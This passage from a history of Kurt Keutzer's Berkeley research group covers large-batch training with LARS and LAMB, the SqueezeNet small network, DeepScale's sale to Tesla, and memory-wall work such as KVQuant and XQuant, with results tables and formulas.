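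The 14-minute run set a record by one minute. A rival team had reached the same 74.9 percent accuracy in 15 minutes on 1,024 NVIDIA GPUs, which You and colleagues considered about as powerful as 2,048 KNLs. But the rival team made 90 passes through the data in that time, while the Berkeley system made 64 in its record run and needed 20 minutes for 90. Stopping earlier is fair if the aim is to reach a certain accuracy, but the record is weak evidence of which system was faster.

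The paper won the best paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Parallel Processing. Before the end of that year, a Google team had beaten its record time, using LARS to train ResNet-50 in 2.2 minutes on a pod of Google's own TPU chips.

### LAMB and BERT

LARS did worse on BERT, a Google language model with about 300 million parameters. You, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* that with LARS, BERT's score fell below the baseline at a batch size of about 16,000, and training failed at 32,000. Yang You developed the replacement, LAMB, as a student researcher at Google Brain, and Demmel and Keutzer were among the paper's ten authors.

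LAMB combines the layer rule from LARS with Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Adam keeps a running average *m* of each parameter's gradient and another, *v*, of its square. LAMB uses these to propose a change *u* for the layer, then rescales it:

*u* = *m* / √*v* + *λw*

*w* ← *w* − *γ* × (*φ*(‖*w*‖) / ‖*u*‖) × *u*.

The term *λw* moves the parameters slightly toward zero, and *φ* keeps the layer's size within set limits so that the update can't become extremely large or small. Dividing by √*v* evens out differences between parameters within a layer, which LARS doesn't do.

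The authors also proved that both methods converge, meaning that the gradient shrinks toward zero. The bounds depend on the average curvature of the error across the layers, while the comparable bound for ordinary training depends on the layer with the highest curvature. This difference fits the explanation for why LARS works, although the proofs leave out some features of the methods used in practice.

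The BERT results below include an F1 score, which measures how closely the model's answers on SQuAD, a reading test, match the correct ones.

| Method | Batch size | Updates | TPU chips | Time | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 512 | 1,000,000 | 16 | 81.4 hours | 90.4 |
| LAMB | 32,768 | 15,625 | 1,024 | 101 minutes | 91.5 |
| LAMB | 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 1,024 | 76 minutes | 90.6 |

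The 76-minute run used larger batches for the first nine-tenths of BERT's training, when the passages of text are short and leave room in memory. Switching to longer passages and a smaller batch could make training unstable, so the researchers repeated the warm-up at that point. The run's F1 score was almost a point lower than that of the 101-minute run but still higher than the original's.

AdamW, a version of Adam, reached only 88.1 at a batch size of 16,000 even after tuning. LAMB needed no new tuning as the batch grew, only a fixed rule for setting the step size and warm-up. That may matter more to users than the record. On ResNet-50 with a batch size of 32,000, LAMB did only slightly better than LARS, reaching 76.4 percent compared with 76.3.

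### Training since the records

Other teams soon beat these times. In *Accelerated Large Batch Optimization of BERT Pretraining in 54 minutes*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2020) modified LAMB and changed how the step size varied during training, which let them use batches of up to 96,000 on 192 rented Amazon servers. For ImageNet, the best time in MLPerf, an industry contest with its own rules, fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Competitors also used more and more chips, so better methods explain only part of the improvement.

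In 2025 and 2026, developers of large language models were using their extra computing power mainly to train bigger models, and a major training run could last for weeks or months. Data parallelism alone is no longer enough for the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, far too much for one GPU, so developers also have to split the model itself. In 2017, You and colleagues saw little use for splitting image networks, whose matrices were small enough for one or two machines. Catanzaro's group at NVIDIA later built Megatron-LM, which splits a language model's matrices across many GPUs.

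The idea behind LARS remained influential after its records were broken. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of training methods, credits it with influencing later methods, particularly LAMB, for training Transformers, the type of network that BERT and today's large language models use. But LAMB did not become the standard for these models. Many developers stayed with AdamW, and some have moved to newer methods such as Muon, which treats each layer's update as a whole matrix.

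## Smaller neural networks, the memory wall and the companies

FireCaffe worked best on networks with few parameters because its machines then had less data to exchange. In 2015 Keutzer and Forrest Iandola began looking for small networks that could run on phones and other devices with little memory. Even the more efficient networks of the time were too large and slow for these devices. In *Small Neural Nets Are Beautiful* (2017), Iandola and Keutzer pointed out that most vision researchers competed on accuracy alone and rarely reported how much energy a network used.

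### SqueezeNet

Image networks of this kind are built from filters, small grids of parameters that slide across the image. A layer's input has several channels, such as the red, green and blue values of a photograph. Each filter covers all the input channels and produces one output channel, so a layer has

input channels × number of filters × filter height × filter width

parameters, plus one constant per filter. A 3×3 filter therefore has nine times as many parameters as a 1×1 filter. The 1×1 filter can't combine neighboring pixels, but it can still combine channels.

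In *SqueezeNet*, Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016) built a network mainly from blocks called Fire modules. Each module has a "squeeze" layer of 1×1 filters, which reduces the number of channels, followed by an "expand" layer of 1×1 and 3×3 filters. The squeeze layer leaves fewer input channels for the 3×3 filters, which use more parameters than 1×1 filters.

The first Fire module takes in 96 channels. It has 16 squeeze filters, 64 expand filters of size 1×1 and 64 of size 3×3, so its parameters are:

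- squeeze: 96 × 16 + 16 = 1,552
- expand, 1×1: 16 × 64 + 64 = 1,088
- expand, 3×3: 16 × 64 × 9 + 64 = 9,280

The total is 11,920. An ordinary layer that turned 96 channels into 128 with 3×3 filters would need 110,720, about nine times as many.

SqueezeNet also leaves out the large layers at the end of AlexNet that connect every input to every output. One of those layers takes up 67 megabytes, 14 times as much as all of SqueezeNet.

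Top-1 accuracy is how often the network's first guess is correct, and top-5 accuracy is how often the correct label is among its five best guesses. Deep Compression, a method by co-author Song Han, removes parameters close to zero, stores the rest with fewer bits and encodes the result compactly.

| Network | Compression | Size | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | None | 240 MB | 57.2% | 80.3% |
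| AlexNet | Deep Compression | 6.9 MB | 57.2% | 80.3% |
| SqueezeNet | None | 4.8 MB | 57.5% | 80.3% |
| SqueezeNet | Deep Compression, 8-bit | 0.66 MB | 57.5% | 80.3% |

Stronger compression brought SqueezeNet down to about 480 kilobytes. This is 510 times smaller than the uncompressed AlexNet, the comparison used in the paper, and about 14 times smaller than the compressed AlexNet. The second comparison shows that the savings from better design and compression can add to each other.

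The search for SqueezeNet followed the design method of Mescal, Keutzer's earlier project on specialized processors. The group tried over 1,000 designs, using FireCaffe to train each on up to 128 GPUs. In one experiment, accuracy stopped improving once half the filters in the expand layers were 3×3. Few researchers looked for this point, so Iandola and Keutzer suspected that many published networks had parameters that did not improve accuracy.

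SqueezeNet spread quickly. Several programming frameworks included it, Qualcomm and ARM processors ran it, and the second version of "Not Hotdog", an app from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, used it. But Iandola and Keutzer listed two weaknesses. Other networks soon surpassed its accuracy, and it needed nearly as much arithmetic as AlexNet despite having so few parameters. Google's MobileNets reduced the arithmetic by applying each 3×3 filter to a single channel. In 2019 Keutzer and others introduced FBNet, a family of networks designed by a program that searched possible layers for combinations suited to the target hardware.

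Keutzer later came to think that network design mattered less than it had seemed, and he argued this in a keynote at MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems (slides: *GenAI Efficiency is About More than Models*, Allport, Dong and colleagues, 2024). SqueezeNet has only about three times as many parameters as LeNet, a digit-reading network from 1998, but its training data had 20 times as many images and the hardware was thousands of times faster.

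### DeepScale and Tesla

Iandola and Keutzer founded DeepScale in 2015 to put small vision networks in cars. The idea came partly from Berkeley Deep Drive, a research group whose sponsors included Ford, Bosch and Samsung. In AI Time Journal's *Interview with Forrest Iandola, CEO and Co-Founder of DeepScale*, Iandola recalls that the sponsors' experimental cars carried many servers in the trunk, which was too expensive for a mass-market car. Small networks also let carmakers send less data to each car when updating them.

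DeepScale's first product, Carver21, used cameras to find vehicles, pedestrians and lanes. According to *Tesla Bets on Slim Neural Nets*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Carver21 ran three networks in parallel within a limit of 0.6 trillion operations per second. Iandola said that the company's networks were 10 times as efficient as traditional ones in some cases and 100 times in others, but cited no tests to support this. Carmakers could buy individual parts of the software, while Mobileye, the market leader, sold its camera, processor and software together.

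Tesla bought DeepScale in 2019. The startup had raised $18.5 million from investors, according to Fortune (2019). The price was not public, but SiliconANGLE's *Tesla buys computer vision startup DeepScale* (2019) quotes one analyst's estimate of $40 million. Iandola joined Tesla's Autopilot team, and at least 10 other DeepScale engineers and researchers moved too, according to The Drive's *Tesla Beefs Up Autonomy Effort With DeepScale Acqui-Hire*. Tesla may have wanted the staff as much as the software.

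### The memory wall

SqueezeNet was small enough to fit in the memory on some chips. Large language models are not, and they can spend much more time moving data than doing arithmetic. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the memory wall in 1995. Suppose a processor does one operation per cycle and has to fetch data from main memory for every fifth operation. If each fetch takes more than five cycles, memory limits the speed, and a faster processor won't help.

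Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, measured how the gap had grown over 20 years:

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3.0 times | 60,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 100 times |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 times | 30 times |

Bandwidth is the amount of data that can move per second. The paper also estimates that every two years between 2018 and 2022, the size of leading language models grew 410 times, while the memory on one GPU only doubled. The growth rate for models is a poor guide to the long run, as Gholami and colleagues recognized. It would imply growth of more than three million times in five years, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the actual growth over roughly five years at more than a thousand times. The hardware rates cover a much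 longer period and are more reliable.

The memory wall slows language models because they write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each new token, the chip must read all the model's parameters from memory, and it uses each for only one multiplication and one addition. If a parameter takes two bytes, that is one operation per byte. Nvidia's H100 GPU can do 378 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, according to *XQuant* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025). Its arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

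Gholami and colleagues demonstrated the effect by running two models of almost the same size on an Intel processor. BERT processes a whole passage at once, so it can use each parameter many times after loading it from memory. GPT-2 generates one token at a time, and it took much longer even though the two models did similar amounts of arithmetic.

A company that serves many users can reduce the waste by reading each parameter once and using it for all of them. But each user's conversation has its own stored data, which the chip can't share among users.

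The paper proposes changes to training, to the models and to the chips. During training, software can discard intermediate results and recompute them later, which can cut memory use to as little as a fifth but requires 20 percent more arithmetic. For inference, developers can use smaller models, remove unneeded parameters, or store parameters with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Quantizing to 4 bits had little effect on accuracy, but going lower was harder. Chip designers could give up some peak speed for larger and better-organized memory.

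Two years later, Patel and Singh still found memory to be the main limit on language models. High-bandwidth memory had also been in short supply since 2025, and they cited a forecast that the shortage would last until at least the end of 2027.

One part of the problem has become easier. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several parts of a layer share the same stored data. For a text of 128,000 tokens, Llama 2 7B would need 68.7 gigabytes for this data, while the slightly larger Llama 3 8B needs 17.2. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention cuts the original amount roughly tenfold. But the data still grows with the length of the text, so longer texts can cancel out the reduction.

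### KVQuant

The stored data consists of keys and values. In each layer, a language model computes a key and a value for every token, both of them long lists of numbers. To produce the next token, it compares the current token with all the earlier keys to decide how much weight to give each value. Software keeps the keys and values in a store called the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Its size in bytes is

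2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number × tokens.

LLaMA-7B's cache takes up half a megabyte per token. With 128,000 tokens, it takes up 64 gigabytes, about five times as much as the model's parameters.

*KVQuant* (2024), by Coleman Hooper, Sehoon Kim and others in the Berkeley group, shrinks the cache by quantization. With 3 bits, each number is rounded to one of eight levels. If those levels are evenly spaced, one unusually large number stretches the scale and leaves few levels for the others.

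The researchers found that the large numbers in keys tend to occur at the same positions in every token's list, so they gave each position its own scale. They quantized the keys before the rotation that marks each token's place in the text, because the rotation mixes neighboring positions in the list and blurs this pattern. They also placed the eight levels where errors would do the most harm, and stored the most extreme 1 percent of numbers separately at full precision.

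The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Cache | Size at 128,000 tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 64.0 GB | 5.68 |
| Simple 3-bit | 12.0 GB | 10.87 |
| KVQuant, 3-bit | 13.3 GB | 5.75 |
| Simple 2-bit | 8.0 GB | 11,779 |
| KVQuant, 2-bit | 9.3 GB | 6.01 |

At 3 bits, the cache is 4.8 times smaller with almost no loss. The 2-bit version also has good perplexity here, but perplexity alone can miss serious damage. The 2-bit version did badly on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text. On a version of Llama 2 adapted for long texts, the average RULER score was 56.4 with the original cache, 53.7 at 3 bits and 36.5 at 2 bits.

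The paper's title mentions a context of 10 million tokens, the length of text whose cache would fit on eight GPUs if stored at 2 bits per value. The accuracy tests went up to about 32,000 tokens, so they don't show that a model could make good use of that much text.

### XQuant and computing inside memory

XQuant saves memory by doing more arithmetic. A layer computes its keys and values by multiplying the same input, *X*, by two tables of parameters. Tomar and colleagues store a quantized *X* and recompute the keys and values from it as needed. In older models, *X* is the same size as one key, so storing *X* in place of a key and a value halves the cache even without quantization. The extra arithmetic adds little time as long as the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle while data arrives from memory.

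On Llama 2 7B, a 4-bit *X* took up 7.7 times less memory than the original cache, and perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.54. A rival method, KIVI, had a perplexity of 6.42 at about the same size. A second version, XQuant-CL, stores mostly the differences in *X* from one layer to the next, which are small and easy to quantize. This cut memory use by a factor of 10 for a rise in perplexity of only 0.01, or by a factor of 12.5 for a rise of 0.1.

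The gains are smaller on models with grouped-query attention, now the default in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Their keys and values are already so small that storing *X* for Llama 3.1 8B would double the cache. XQuant first compresses *X* to the combined size of a key and a value, so it saves no more memory than quantizing the cache directly at the same number of bits. But it loses less accuracy. At 2 bits, its perplexity was 7.74, compared with 9.95 for KIVI and 6.24 for the uncompressed model.

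Recomputing also becomes slow for long texts, which is where the cache causes the most trouble. The researchers estimate that on an H100, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck beyond about 2,300 tokens for Llama 2 7B and 40,600 for Llama 3.1 8B. They acknowledge that the method may add delay on current hardware, but expect it to become more worthwhile as arithmetic keeps improving faster than memory.

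In *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026), Zhao, Kim and colleagues, including Keutzer, consider chips that do arithmetic inside flash memory, the kind used for storage in phones. Flash holds a lot of data but wears out after a limited number of writes, which is a problem for the KV cache because it grows with every token. They write a fixed dictionary of number lists to the flash once, then record each new key or value as a combination of a few dictionary entries, which takes far less space.

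This reduced cache traffic 15-fold with limited loss of accuracy. Using a mathematical model of the hardware, the researchers calculated that inference would be 3.1 times as fast as on a standard system for short texts and 4.4 times as fast for long ones, though a real device could be slower. Patel and Singh also regard computing in or near memory, as an addition to GPUs, as the most promising near-term response to the memory wall.

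### Keutzer's views on chips and software

Keutzer explained his preference for small devices in the 2023 interview with Rangasayee. The interview served partly as marketing, since SiMa.ai, which makes chips for such devices, published it on its website. Keutzer expected computing to grow both in the cloud and on devices. He chose to work on devices because an engineer can fit the whole design to one task, while a cloud system has to handle many kinds of work. He added that lessons from devices could then make the cloud more efficient.

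He was ready to bet money that his side could make any customer's network work with 8-bit integers without losing accuracy. He said some large companies were already deciding between 4 and 8 bits. But he conceded that this might take some of the best specialists in the world, whom most customers don't have. Rangasayee replied that many customers wouldn't change their networks at all. KVQuant partly supports both sides, since very low precision worked well only after a lot of careful engineering.

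Keutzer also advised chip designers to plan for transformers. He thought the success of transformers was partly social, because thousands of researchers were working to improve them. In the MLSys talk a year later, he also suggested a technical reason, that transformers may be better at using many processors at once as they grow.

Keutzer thought software was the key to success for chip startups, and cited one whose software team was twice the size of its hardware team. He also thought startups should first deliver complete products for a few industries. The first company he invested in focused on easy-to-use tools instead, and by his account it struggled for about 14 years until it changed course.

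In the talk, Keutzer recalled a workshop in the early 1990s where he had offered to cut a chip's power use by 20 percent through logic optimization. Bob Brodersen, a Berkeley professor, replied that he could cut it by a factor of 2,000 by changing the application. Keutzer said it took him 10 years to accept that Brodersen was right.

The talk's main subject was systems that combine language models with search, databases and other software. One example was LLMCompiler, from his Berkeley group. If a user asks for a meeting with two people, LLMCompiler plans the steps as a directed acyclic graph, the same kind of structure DAGON used for circuits. It can then look up both email addresses at the same time before creating the invitation.

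### Later companies and current work

Keutzer founded Nexusflow in 2023 with Jiantao Jiao, a Berkeley colleague, and Jian Zhang. The company built software that turned requests in plain English into commands for business tools, starting with computer security. This is difficult because one request may need ten or more commands, each with dozens of settings. Nexusflow's 13-billion-parameter model, NexusRaven-V2, was more accurate than GPT-4 in a comparison that Allport and colleagues present. They also admit that no model had yet given acceptable results on more than two of the benchmarks.

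The same slides describe SigIQ.ai, whose tutoring software checks the facts in a lesson against outside sources and marks those it can't confirm. Keutzer also invested in BabbleLabs, a speech technology startup, and by 2023 he had invested in or advised more than 30 startups.

In 2023 Keutzer was still a professor at Berkeley and co-director of Berkeley Deep Drive. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 paper lists him at the university. He has also worked with Sebastian Nehrdich on MITRA, a system that translates Sanskrit, Tibetan and classical Chinese texts. By 2024 the team had collected about 850,000 Sanskrit sentences paired with English translations.
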